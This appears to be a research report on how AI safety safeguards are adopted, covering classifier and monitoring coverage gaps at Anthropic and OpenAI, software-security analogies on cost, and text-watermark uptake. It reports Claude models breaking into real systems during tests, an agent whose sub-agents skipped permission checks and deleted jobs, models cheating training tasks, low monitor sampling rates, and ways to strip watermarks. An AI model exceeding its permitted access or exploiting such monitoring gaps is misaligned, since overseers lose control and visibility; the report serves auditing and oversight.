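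Anthropic disclosed in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, that it had run contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 contractors had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated kinds of attacker that Anthropic worries about.

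The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the recording of anything the classifiers would have flagged, so there were no alerts for eleven months.

Anthropic later had a model search what the contractors had written, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from people whose job was to attack the model. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

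So the gap probably did little harm, but it is still a serious failure of coverage because the system would not have revealed any misuse. Anthropic concluded that there were now more likely to be similar problems it didn't know about.

Outsiders surveying uptake would also have missed the gap. Anthropic had published research on the classifiers and ran them on its public products, so any reasonable survey would have recorded a "yes". Even the company's own February 2026 risk report left out the contractor platforms. Anthropic has since raised that report's risk level from "very low" to "low".

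Other exemptions are deliberate. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that organisations testing its models' hacking abilities, and some early-access partners, use models with reduced safeguards. This is reasonable, because nobody can measure what a model can do if a classifier keeps stopping it.

But exempt traffic can be riskier than ordinary traffic. In four cases, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during such tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

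Exempting even a little traffic can greatly reduce a safeguard's coverage of dangerous activity. If a company exempts 1% of its traffic and that 1% includes a fifth of the most dangerous activity, the safeguard covers at most 80% of that activity, even though the company can truthfully say it protects 99% of requests.

### Monitoring that misses some activity

AI companies also monitor the agents their own staff use. This monitoring usually happens after the agents have acted, when a model reads records of what they did and passes anything suspicious to a person.

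Published figures on how much an adopted technique covers are rare. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, produced one for OpenAI. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports METR's estimate that between 75% and 94% of internal agent traffic from models at least as capable as GPT-5.5 was eligible for monitoring.

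"Eligible" means that the system could have examined the traffic, which is a weaker claim than "monitored". Between 6% and 25% of traffic was outside the system altogether, and the width of that range suggests that coverage is hard to measure even with good access.

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports on three weeks of work, with access to OpenAI's code and interviews with about a dozen of its staff. It covers the system as it stood on 21 July 2026 and does not assess changes already under way, so the current figure may be different.

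Anthropic monitored some kinds of traffic far more fully than others, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's report. One monitor read every output of a certain type from common agent tools. A second monitor, which could also see the instructions behind each output, read 25% of the consequential actions by common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic that involved tools, and about 0.02% of everything else.

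A company that reads a 0.2% sample of ten million exchanges could describe all of them as "monitored". Those 20,000 exchanges are enough to estimate how often a common problem occurs, but a single dangerous exchange has a 499 in 500 chance of going unread.

Some activity left no record. One Anthropic employee, whose use of AI was neither logged nor monitored, gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents, which ran without permission checks, and one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this without a record. Anthropic has since introduced controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the permission checks.

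At the end of August, Anthropic acknowledged that its monitoring had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations. It had watched some high-risk tests in real time but mostly reviewed a sample of records afterwards. It has since extended monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on its most advanced models.

Even when records are complete, investigators can miss cases if they choose the wrong set to search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company first searched about 141,000 records of tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, and found three of the four break-ins. The company came across the fourth while gathering material for METR, in a set of records that the first search had overlooked. It then scanned 481 million records, which it could do only because it had kept them, and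 found no further cases as serious as those four.

People can also undo a monitor's work. Anthropic uses automated monitors to find faulty training tasks, such as those a model can pass by cheating. In some cases a human reviewer dismissed a correct flag as a false alarm, so the faulty task stayed in use longer than it should have. This failure is much like the one with permission prompts, except that the people making the decisions were the company's own specialists.

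In METR's October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) considered how much reassurance such a system provides. Their best guess was that the company was right to rate the risk as low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited and less because of the safeguards or the models' training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

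Low harm is poor evidence that a safeguard works, because harm may be low for another reason. If the main reason is that models are not yet capable enough to cause much harm, we can't count on harm staying low as they improve, even if the monitoring stays the same.

METR describes its review as relatively lightweight. It based the review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it tested the company's argument but did not inspect the monitoring itself. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, and METR says its conclusions did not change.

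### What an auditor should ask for

An auditor who asks "do you use this technique?" will mostly learn about uptake. Coverage and fidelity call for more specific requests, and the failures at Anthropic suggest what they should be:

| What to ask for | The kind of failure it would expose |
|---|---|
| A list of every way to reach the model, with the amount of traffic on each | Contractor platforms that a risk report leaves out |
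| A list of exemptions, each with an owner, a reason and an end date | An internal setting that ends up applying to 50,000 outsiders |
| Logs that keep running when the safeguard is off | An exemption that hides its own effects |
| The share of each kind of traffic that is eligible for monitoring, actually read, and passed to a person | A "monitored" system that reads 0.2% of some traffic |
| A random sample of dismissed alerts | Reviewers who wave through real problems |
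| Tests on the live system | A safeguard that exists in the documents but is not running |

The auditor should build the list of routes from billing or network records where possible, because a team listing them from memory will leave out any platform it has forgotten.

Live tests are the most direct check. The auditor uses every route open to real users to send requests that should trigger the safeguard but would be harmless to answer. Testing only the public chatbot would not have revealed the problem on the contractor platforms.

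An auditor can detect a switched-off safeguard with very few requests. If a classifier normally blocks 95% of the test requests, the chance that three in a row get through by accident is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000. Detecting a weakened safeguard takes more requests. An auditor would need roughly 200 on each route to have a good chance of telling a classifier that blocks 90% from one that blocks 95%. It makes sense to run the short test often, and the long one after each new model or change of threshold.

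When a safeguard depends on a person, the auditor has to test the person too. Airports test their screeners by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage. A company could put an occasional fake dangerous command among its permission prompts, as Anthropic's vendor did, and record how many its own engineers approve on an ordinary working day. Because the engineers would be working on their own projects, this test would avoid the main objection to the 1,053-tester study.

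Finally, an auditor should assess a monitor's coverage separately from its ability to detect anything. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) lists these as separate claims for outside evaluators to test. The first is that monitors cover every internal use of a model, and the second is that they would notice an agent operating outside the company's control. A company could monitor every internal use and still miss such an agent. The UK government's AI Security Institute warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are still poorly understood.

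Little of this can be done from outside the company, but inside access is becoming more common. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In October, Anthropic began carrying out its plan to embed outside evaluators, starting with six METR staff. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

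## Testing whether cost is the reason

Knowing which safeguards a company leaves out does not explain why it leaves them out. If cost is the reason, developers should adopt cheap techniques more widely than expensive ones, and more developers should adopt a technique when its cost falls. To test this fairly, researchers have to compare techniques that work equally well and check whether developers who blame cost adopt a technique once it is cheap.

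Even this evidence would not settle the matter, because cost is only one side of the decision. In a simple model, a developer adopts a technique if

p × b > c

where p is the developer's own estimate of the chance that the technique works, b is what the developer would gain if it did, and c is the cost. Suppose a company gives a monitor a 50% chance of working, would gain $400,000 a year from one that worked, and would have to pay $300,000 a year for it. The expected gain is $200,000, so the company declines.

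The company would buy the monitor at half the price, but it would also buy it at full price if better evidence raised p to 80%, or if a demanding new customer raised b to $700,000. So if the company buys the monitor after the price halves, cost was an obstacle, but lowering the price was not the only way to change the decision.

Across many techniques, the rival explanations can produce the same pattern as cost:

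| Rival explanation | Why expensive techniques would go unused | A comparison that would separate it from cost |
|---|---|---|
| Immaturity | Prototypes are slow, and nobody has turned them into products | One finished technique on two kinds of hardware, where it costs different amounts |
| Weak efficacy | Engineers do not bother to speed up a method they doubt | One technique at a constant price, before and after strong evidence that it works |
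| Low demand | Customers who do not value safety object to any cost | Two companies that face the same cost but have different customers |

Software security has natural versions of the first and third comparisons.

### Defences against memory corruption

Programs written in C and C++ manage the computer's memory directly, so a small mistake can let a program read or overwrite memory it should not touch. Attackers use these mistakes to take control of the program. In *SoK: Eternal War in Memory*, Szekeres, Payer and colleagues (2013) compared the defences researchers had invented over about 30 years and concluded that those which slow programs by more than roughly 10% tend not to come into wide use. Some people in the industry put the limit at 5%.

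Their comparison included these defences:

| Defence | What it does | Average slowdown | In use in 2013? | Compatibility problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-executable data | Stops the computer from running data as if it were code | 0% | Yes | Programs that write new code as they run |
| Stack cookies | Places a secret value in memory and checks that nothing has overwritten it | 0% | Yes | None listed |
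| Address randomisation | Puts code and data in unpredictable places | 0% | Yes | Code that cannot be moved |
| Shadow stack | Keeps a second copy of the addresses a program returns to | 5% | No | Some kinds of error handling |
| Control-flow integrity | Blocks jumps to places the programmer did not intend | 16% | No | Older libraries and separately built modules |
| Baggy Bounds Checking | Checks that the program stays inside each object in memory | 60% | No | None listed |
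| SoftBound with CETS | Enforces complete memory safety | 116% | No | Older libraries |

The full comparison has the same split. Every defence in use had an average slowdown of about zero, and every unused one had a slowdown of at least 5%. Many of the unused defences were stronger, so weak efficacy can't explain why they went unused. Attackers could get past all the widely used ones, while SoftBound with CETS would stop every attack of this kind.

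The evidence for the 10% figure is weaker than its fame suggests. No defence in the comparison had an average slowdown between 0% and 5%, so the data would fit a limit of 1% just as well. The defences' inventors measured most of the slowdowns themselves, using different machines and test programs. The shadow stack figure comes from a version that Szekeres and colleagues wrote to estimate the slowdown, not from a finished product that the industry had rejected.

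Compatibility is a bigger problem for the cost hypothesis. Seven of the ten unused defences had trouble with older libraries or separately built modules, and none of the defences in use did. A company might have rejected those seven even if they had no cost. Szekeres and colleagues say that incompatibility was the main reason PointGuard, a defence that encrypts the addresses a program stores, was not adopted. Baggy Bounds Checking is better evidence for the cost hypothesis, since it had no listed compatibility problem and still went unused.

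### One defence at two costs

Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, provides a cleaner test. Address randomisation originally left the main program at a fixed location on most Linux systems. Moving it as well requires building the program as a "position-independent executable", or PIE. This slows programs by 5 to 10% on older 32-bit PC chips, which have few registers (the small stores a processor works from), and by much less on 64-bit chips.

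According to Ubuntu's *Default compiler and linker flags*, Ubuntu's developers at first used PIE only for selected security-critical programs. In October 2016 they made it the default on 64-bit PCs. The reason they gave fits this change. They said PIE had no noticeable effect on performance on chips with enough registers, so the added security was worth having.

This is good evidence for the cost hypothesis because the organisation, the technique and its maturity were the same, and the main difference was the cost. Other Linux developers reasoned in the same way. Jelinek (2015) quotes a 2015 discussion in *F22 System Wide Change* in which Miloslav Trmač, who worked on Fedora Linux, considered whether to use PIE by default. He was convinced that 64-bit systems should, but was torn about 32-bit ones, where he recalled an overhead of around 10%.

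Two details complicate this. Ubuntu had supported 64-bit PCs for more than a decade before it changed the default, so low overhead did not lead to quick adoption. In October 2017, Ubuntu extended PIE to every type of chip it supported, including those where it was still slow, because its developers had decided the security benefit was large enough. In the simple model, this is a rise in b with c unchanged.

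Or 32-bit computers may have stopped mattering much. Trmač also suggested in 2015 that they weren't worth worrying about, and that Fedora might as well make its defaults consistent. Either way, the slowdown from PIE affected where Ubuntu used it first, but did not keep it off the slower chips permanently.

### A cheap technique that still did not spread

Control-flow integrity was one of the defences that seemed to add too much runtime overhead in 2013. Production compilers, the tools that turn source code into finished programs, began including it in 2014. In 2025, the security researcher Úlfar Erlingsson listed it among four protections that had low overhead and needed no special hardware. If overhead had been the main obstacle, control-flow integrity should have spread widely.

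Control-flow integrity spread on Android but not on ordinary Linux. For *Twenty years later*, Houy and Bartel (2024) built a tool that detects it in finished programs. They found it in about 29% of the program files in Android 13, but in under 1% of those in Ubuntu and Debian, two versions of Linux. The tool misses some protected files, so the Android figure may be too low, but that could not explain such a large difference.

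Houy and Bartel suggest several reasons. Building a program with control-flow integrity takes more memory and processing power, and it can make a working program crash if the code breaks certain rules. Android's developers patched the method to prevent crashes. On Linux, each program's developers mostly have to turn on control-flow integrity and deal with the crashes themselves.

In an invented example, 1,000 projects each need two weeks of an engineer's time to fix the crashes. That adds up to about 40 years of work, even if the protected programs then run only 1% slower. A single company that controls the whole system can share one team's fixes across all its programs, while volunteer projects each have to find an engineer with two weeks to spare.

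Erlingsson (2025), in *How to Secure Existing C and C++ Software without Memory Safety*, reports that use of his four protections is "the exception, not the rule". He blames a shortage of security expertise and investment, and wants developers to be able to turn on all four with a single setting. He helped invent control-flow integrity, so he may be optimistic about what it can do, but he is more believable when he admits that few people use it. Houy, Kreyssig and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: A Practical Guideline and Taxonomy to LLVM's Control Flow Integrity*, add that developers have had no guidance on applying control-flow integrity to real software.

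Expertise and engineers' time are costs too. A study that measured only slowdown would have wrongly predicted that Linux developers would use control-flow integrity, because the slowdown is small.

### Memory tagging

Memory tagging catches many of the same mistakes with help from the processor. The processor labels each 16-byte block of memory with one of 16 tags, and each pointer (a stored memory address) carries the tag of the block it should lead to. If a faulty program follows a pointer to the wrong block, the tags usually differ and the program crashes instead of doing what the attacker wants. With random tags, the chance of catching a bad access is 15 in 16.

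The slowdown depends heavily on the chip. In *ARM MTE Performance in Practice (Extended Version)*, Noh, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the strict mode, which blocks a bad access before it takes effect. On the fastest core of Google's Pixel 8 phone, standard test programs took 56% longer on average. One of them took 6.6 times as long, and without it the average slowdown would be about 36%. On Apple's M5 chip, the average slowdown was 2%.

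The Apple result is preliminary, and the two averages come from different sets of test programs. On AmpereOne, a server chip, the average was 10% with the older tests that Noh and colleagues used for the Pixel and 3% with the newer ones they used for Apple. The choice of tests therefore affects the average, but by much too little to explain the whole gap between the Pixel and the M5.

A looser mode reports a bad access slightly later but slows the processor less. It slowed the Pixel 8's fastest and slowest cores by about 8% on average and its middle ones by 18%.

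The closest comparison here with cost held constant is between two developers' choices on the Pixel 8. The phone went on sale in October 2023 with memory tagging built in, but Google never switched it on by default. Android Developers' *Arm Memory Tagging Extension (MTE)* advises against it for normal use because it might make a device slower or less stable. Yet GrapheneOS, a privacy-focused version of Android made by a separate team, began using tagging across its system in October 2023 too.

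Both teams had the same chip, so they probably chose differently because their users want different things. People install GrapheneOS because they care about security, so they may forgive an occasional crash. Most Pixel owners presumably just want their apps to work. Low demand explains the difference better than cost does, although Google's worry about stability is also reasonable, since tagging can crash an app over an old bug that had never caused problems.

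Apple went furthest in 2025, when it announced always-on tagging in strict mode for the core of the iPhone 17's operating system and more than 70 other processes (*Memory Integrity Enforcement*). Apple had worked on it for about five years and gave up chip area, processor speed and memory for it. It limited the number of checks by tagging only the smaller pieces of memory that its software could not protect in other ways.

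Tagging has little overhead on Apple's chips because Apple wanted it enough to design the chips around it, which is the reverse of the usual explanation for adoption. Researchers who surveyed techniques and found that those with low overhead were widely used might conclude that low overhead causes adoption, when companies had really reduced the overhead because they had already decided to adopt the techniques.

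### A mistaken guess about the Pixel 11

Google's Pixel 11 shows how easily outsiders blame cost. The phone launched in August 2026 without working memory tagging. GrapheneOS wrote in *Pixel 11 doesn't yet meet the GrapheneOS security standards* that the hardware almost certainly lacked the feature and that Google appeared to have cut it "to save money".

Later evidence weakened that explanation. According to *GrapheneOS 支援 Pixel 11 的條件* (2026), an article on a Chinese-language community site, the team decided within days that the chip did have some support for tagging, but guessed that Google had removed the parts that made it fast. In November the team tested tagging on the phone and found that performance was similar to earlier Pixels. *GrapheneOS for Pixel 11 is almost here* (Simons, 2026) reports that the team judged the phone's performance "more than good enough".

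*Pixel 11 gains the missing security feature that held back GrapheneOS support* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Google's December update then enabled tagging. The Chinese-language article reports finding no explanation from Google for the delay as of mid-November. The software may not have been ready. The GrapheneOS developers know these phones extremely well, and they still guessed wrong about the hardware. Outsiders who guess why an AI company left out a safeguard usually have much less information.

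### A safer language that also saves time

Another approach is to write programs in a language that prevents most memory mistakes, such as Rust, which Google adopted for parts of Android. Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, writes that Google chose Rust for security and that its effect on speed of development was "the biggest surprise". Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and Google had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as those in C++.

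Memory mistakes fell below 20% of Android's security vulnerabilities in 2025, compared with an industry norm of around 70%. Google found one potential memory vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, which it fixed before release, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million lines in its C and C++ code. That comparison somewhat overstates Rust's advantage, because people have had many more years to find mistakes in the older code. Google's programmers also chose which parts of Android to write in Rust, so some of the time savings could come from easier projects.

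Rust seems to have a negative tax, but Google adopted it before knowing that. A developer can only act on the cost it expects, so a technique that would save money can go unused for years if everyone assumes it's expensive. To test the cost hypothesis properly, researchers would need to know what developers expected a technique to cost when they decided whether to use it.

Android's developers write much of their new code in Rust but have not tried to rewrite the tens of millions of older lines. That looks like a response to cost, since rewriting working code takes a lot of work and changing the language of new code takes fairly little. But Google also thinks that preventing mistakes in new code quickly brings large security gains, so the expected benefit is another reason to start there.

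### Shlegeris's two kinds of developer

Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has tried to say when cost should matter. Redwood's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* (2026) starts from a common picture in which developers give up a limited amount of usefulness for safety. As with Christiano's alignment tax, safety advocates can then either reduce how much usefulness safety requires developers to give up or persuade developers to give up more.

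The picture is accurate when the developer spends efficiently, which Shlegeris expects in two situations. In the first, the developer shares the adviser's beliefs about the risks but is in a hurry, perhaps because it thinks a less careful rival would do more harm if it caught up. In the second, the developer cares less about the risks but makes concessions, up to a fixed total cost, to people who care more, such as valued employees who might threaten to quit. If those people can choose the safety measures, they will choose the ones that provide the most safety for the cost.

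The picture fails when the pressure comes from people with different beliefs, such as regulators, the public or poorly informed staff. The developer then chooses what will satisfy them. Laws have to name particular measures in advance that officials can check. Outside risk assessors have to concentrate on what they can justify to their audience. A developer can therefore choose a measure that is easy to explain and verify over a better one that costs the same.

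Suppose a company can use 2% of its computing for safety, and each of two options would take all of it. A monitor on its internal agents would remove 20% of the risk, and a filter on its public chatbot would remove 5%. A company that uses its computing efficiently picks the monitor. A company worried about a regulator may pick the filter, because the regulator can test the filter with a few prompts but cannot see the monitor. Both options use the same amount of computing, so cost can't explain the choice between them.

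Shlegeris expects both kinds of situation to occur, and thinks lost usefulness might account for less than half of what makes a measure politically feasible. A rule that only capped the yearly risk of an AI takeover would tie feasibility to lost usefulness again, because companies would look for the way to meet the cap that lost the least usefulness. He thinks such a rule is unlikely, since he expects companies to run risks so high that a government that agreed with him about them would take much more drastic action.

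His account is an argument and includes no data on what companies do. Part of it is also hard to test because, for a developer that doesn't share the adviser's priorities, he defines usefulness as whatever the developer's decision process values. By that definition, any safety measure the developer refuses without outside pressure must have reduced usefulness too much. Testing the theory therefore requires a separate way to measure cost, as does testing the cost hypothesis.

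### What AI companies have done

Some of Anthropic's conduct fits the efficient case. It runs monitors based on interpretability tools, which outsiders could hardly have known to demand. It also began using bioweapon classifiers in May 2025, even though it had estimated that a similar system would add 23.7% to computing costs, more than twice the supposed 10% limit from software security. The deployed classifiers may have cost less than the estimate, but a fixed limit on cost is unlikely to explain the decision.

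Outside pressure could also explain why Anthropic adopted the classifiers. The company had publicly promised stronger protections for more dangerous models, and anyone can test a classifier by sending it a forbidden question. One decision at one company isn't enough to show whether cost or outside pressure was the reason.

Shortened safety testing is more promising evidence, because it is fairly clear what a company loses by testing longer. Each extra week can delay a release while competitors keep releasing their models. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety testing of its GPT-4o model into one week to meet a launch date. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some staff and outside groups only days to test new models, compared with several months previously. Both newspapers relied largely on unnamed sources.

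OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. If so, a shorter test isn't necessarily worse, and stopping early might be efficient. But one person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers discovered some dangerous capabilities only two months into the work. If that is typical, a test of a few days would miss such capabilities. The most useful figure would be the share of serious problems that testers found in each week of earlier, longer tests.

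The reports also fit Shlegeris's second case. Outsiders can easily see whether a company publishes safety results for a new model, but not how many days the testers had. A company that wanted to satisfy the public while spending as little as possible would keep publishing the report and shorten the testing. This doesn't prove that OpenAI had that motive, since a company that honestly thought the extra weeks were worthless would do the same.

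Cost is a weaker explanation when companies leave cheap measures unused. Software for watermarking images is free and takes very little computing, yet Rijsbosch and colleagues detected no machine-readable marking in most of the image generators they tested. Low demand or lack of awareness explains this better than cost does.

Visible labels are just as cheap and much easier for the public to check, but they were even rarer. That counts against a simple version of Shlegeris's second case, in which companies choose whatever outsiders can see. Customers can see a label too, and many don't want one on their pictures. OpenAI similarly shelved a text watermark that it feared would drive users away. Losing users would cost the company money, but making the watermark cheaper to run would not keep them.

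Other measures that needed few resources went unused by accident. For example, a wrong setting left Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers off its contractor platforms. Running them there would have taken some computing, but there is no sign that anyone decided against it for that reason. Neither the cost hypothesis nor Shlegeris's account covers mistakes like this, because both assume that someone made a choice.

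### How much cost explains

High cost predicts non-use better than low cost predicts use. In software security, defences that slowed programs a lot rarely spread, and Ubuntu held back PIE where it was slow. But control-flow integrity, free image watermarks and Anthropic's existing classifiers all went unused in places where they would have cost little to run. It is therefore reasonable to think that cost is one important barrier for AI. There is no good evidence that it is the main one, and it doesn't explain well why the low-cost techniques went unused.

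Cost may also matter less for AI than the software record suggests. A phone's owner can easily notice a 10% slowdown and gets nothing visible in return. AI companies have been quickly cutting the cost of running their models, so a safeguard that adds 10% to that cost might delay a price cut by a few months without anyone noticing. But leading AI companies are often short of computing power, and a safeguard that uses 10% of it leaves less for paying customers or for training the next model.

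The main gap in the data is that companies publish the safeguards they adopted but not the ones they rejected, so nobody can tell whether the rejected ones cost more. The published costs also come mostly from a few companies and a few techniques, and rarely include the date when each product adopted them. For example, when Anthropic published its cheaper classifier design, researchers had a chance to see whether other developers would follow, but testing this properly would require data on what those developers used before and after.

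An evaluator working inside a company could collect much of the missing data. For each proposed safeguard, the evaluator would record the expected cost, the expected reduction in risk, who asked for it, whether outsiders could check it, and the decision. The expected cost must be recorded before the decision, because people who have rejected a proposal tend to remember it as expensive. There are only a dozen leading developers, but each might consider dozens of proposals a year, which would be enough to see whether they usually adopt the cheaper ones.

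## Raising uptake and measuring the result

In the simple model of a developer's decision, a developer doesn't use a technique when its drawbacks outweigh the expected benefits. Someone who wants wider use can reduce the drawbacks or make the technique compulsory, which adds a penalty for leaving it out. A milder step is to turn it on by default, so that people have to opt out. All three can raise uptake, but higher uptake doesn't guarantee less harm, and figures for uptake are much easier to find than figures for harm.

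### Free certificates for websites

HTTPS encrypts the traffic between a browser and a website so that others on the network can't read or change it. To use HTTPS, a site needs a certificate, a file confirming that it controls its web address. Sites usually had to pay for certificates, and someone had to install and renew them by hand. In December 2015, the non-profit Let's Encrypt began issuing them for free, with software that could fetch and renew them automatically.

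When Let's Encrypt opened, just under 40% of pages loaded in Firefox used HTTPS, according to the service's figures. The share rose to about 58% in June 2017 and 81% in February 2020.

This fits the cost hypothesis, but other things changed too. Google had begun to reward encrypted sites with a slight boost in its search results in 2014, and from July 2018 its Chrome browser in effect penalised going without encryption by labelling every unencrypted page "Not secure".

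By early 2019, Let's Encrypt had more valid certificates in use than all other issuers combined. But some of the sites using them were always-takers, which would have paid for a certificate anyway. Big sites could always afford one, so free certificates probably made the most difference to small sites. Small sites have few visitors, so they hardly affect a figure based on page loads.

The figures also don't measure harm. More encryption almost certainly made eavesdropping harder, but it doesn't stop a website from deceiving its visitors. By late 2020 the security company PhishLabs found HTTPS on 84% of phishing sites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords.

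### Two-factor login

Two-factor login requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, as well as a password. In 2021 Google switched it on for more than 150 million people who had not asked for it, and later reported that the number of these users' accounts being compromised had halved. This figure is unusually useful because it measures harm, but Google's announcement did not compare these accounts with similar ones without the change.

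Changing a default mostly affects people with no strong preference. It has less effect on people who have already chosen something else, such as the Claude Code users who kept their own setting when auto mode became the default.

GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, went further and made two-factor login compulsory. When it announced the rule in May 2022, about 16.5% of its active users had two-factor login. It began enforcing the rule in March 2023, one group at a time. In April 2024 it reported that 95% of the code contributors who were told to comply in 2023 had done so.

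The 16.5% figure covers all active users, while the 95% figure covers only people whom GitHub had told to comply, so together they don't show a rise from 16.5% to 95%. GitHub also reported a 54% increase in use among all active contributors. If that is a relative increase from 16.5%, the new share would be only about 25%.

The rule clearly raised uptake, but GitHub's published results covered enrolment, the kinds of second factor people chose and support requests. They did not show how many fewer accounts attackers had stolen.

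Two-factor login also doesn't stop every theft. In September 2025 attackers sent a fake security email to a programmer who maintained popular packages on npm, a code library that GitHub owns. He entered his password and one-time code on their website, and they used his account to add malicious code to packages with more than two billion downloads a week. A physical security key would have resisted this trick, because it checks the website's address. A rule that accepts any second factor can therefore have high uptake and still leave a serious gap. But one theft doesn't show that two-factor login is useless, since nobody hears about the thefts it prevented.

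### How a text watermark works

Text watermarking is the best AI case for studying uptake, because companies first declined to use it, then one used it voluntarily, and then a law required it.

A language model writes one token at a time, often with several good candidates for each. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of "The weather today was cold and…", where either "overcast" or "grey" would fit. Normally the model uses a random number to choose between them. A watermarking system instead computes that number from a secret key and the preceding few words. The text looks ordinary, but anyone with the key can check whether its words match the choices the key would produce more often than expected by chance.

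SynthID-Text, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2024, works like a tournament between candidate words. In a simplified version:

1. The model draws two candidates according to its usual probabilities.
2. The key and the preceding words give each candidate a 0 or a 1, as if by tossing a coin.
3. The model keeps the candidate with the higher number, or either one if they tie.
4. Later, a detector works out the numbers again for a whole passage and takes the average.

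Text written without the key averages about 0.5. When the model draws two different words, at least one of them has a 1 three times out of four, so the chosen words average 0.75. When it draws the same word twice, there is no choice to make and the average stays at 0.5. The coin tosses change with the preceding words, so the system doesn't favour "grey" over "overcast" in general.

If the two draws differ a third of the time, the marked text averages about 0.58. In a 200-word passage, chance alone moves the average by about 0.035 either way (0.5 ÷ √200). A detector that wrongly flags 1% of unmarked passages would catch about half of the marked ones at that length, and about 84% at 400 words.

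If the draws differ only a tenth of the time, as they might in computer code that has to be exact, the average is 0.525. The detector then catches about 5% of 200-word passages and 9% of 400-word ones. Real systems run many rounds of the tournament for each word, which makes the mark stronger, but they have the same difficulty with short or predictable text.

### OpenAI withheld its watermark and Google used one

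The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed this family of methods in 2022 and worked on a version at OpenAI. In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had a working watermark but had not released it. According to The Decoder's summary of the story, *OpenAI has a "highly accurate" ChatGPT text detector* (2024), the watermark had been ready for about a year and was 99.9% effective given enough text. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much text was enough and how often the detector flagged human writing.

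OpenAI surveyed people about an AI detection tool in April 2023, and Willison (2024) quotes the results in *There's a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT*. People worldwide supported the tool by four to one. But 69% of ChatGPT users expected such technology to lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had watermarks and a rival didn't.

The condition about a rival matters because the survey measured what a company would lose by being the only one to adopt the watermark. Willison argued that, with several good models available, watermarking by one company is both ineffective and a competitive disadvantage. Requiring every company to watermark would remove much of that disadvantage, as Leike argued about alignment taxes in general. The survey also recorded only what people said they would do, and some who said they would leave would probably have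 stayed.

OpenAI gave other reasons in an August 2024 update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). The mark survived some paraphrasing, but people could remove it by translating the text or having another model reword it. They could also ask ChatGPT to put a special character between every word and then delete the characters. OpenAI worried that the mark could stigmatise non-native English speakers who use AI to help them write. It also noted that even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms across a large volume of text.

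These doubts about efficacy and side effects are reasonable, but a company afraid of losing customers would also have good reason to emphasise them, so they don't show which concern decided the matter. Computational overhead is an unlikely explanation, since this kind of watermark adds no tokens and Anthropic describes its effect on speed as negligible.

Google, by contrast, put SynthID-Text into its Gemini chatbot in 2024. It first served watermarked answers to some Gemini users and compared the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with those for unwatermarked answers. It found no significant difference across nearly 20 million responses.

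Google may have felt it had less to lose than OpenAI, because most of its income comes from advertising. The reaction was also quiet. CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, finds it strange that Google did something very similar to what Anthropic did without the same backlash. Perhaps few Gemini users heard about it.

### The EU makes marking compulsory

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems new to the EU market. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December, which has now passed. According to the law firm Cobalt, companies do not have to mark content that was in circulation before August.

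The AI Act requires effective and robust marking only as far as this is "technically feasible", taking account of cost and the type of content (quoted in Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Tools that only assist with standard editing are exempt. A large company that breaks the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

About 190 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, also signed a voluntary code on how to comply. Anthropic and OpenAI then went about it very differently:

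| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | August 2026 | 5 October 2026 |
| Chatbot and coding tools | Marked worldwide, with no opt-out | Marked for eligible users in the EU |
| Text from the programming interface (API) | Marked on supported models | Unmarked unless the customer switches it on |
| Who can check text for the mark | Selected organisations | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

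Anthropic applied its watermark worldwide because it had no lasting way to limit the watermark to one region. By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks. Six of the older ones may not mark text reliably if a customer changes certain settings that control how the model picks words. Even so, by the company's account, uptake rose greatly within four months.

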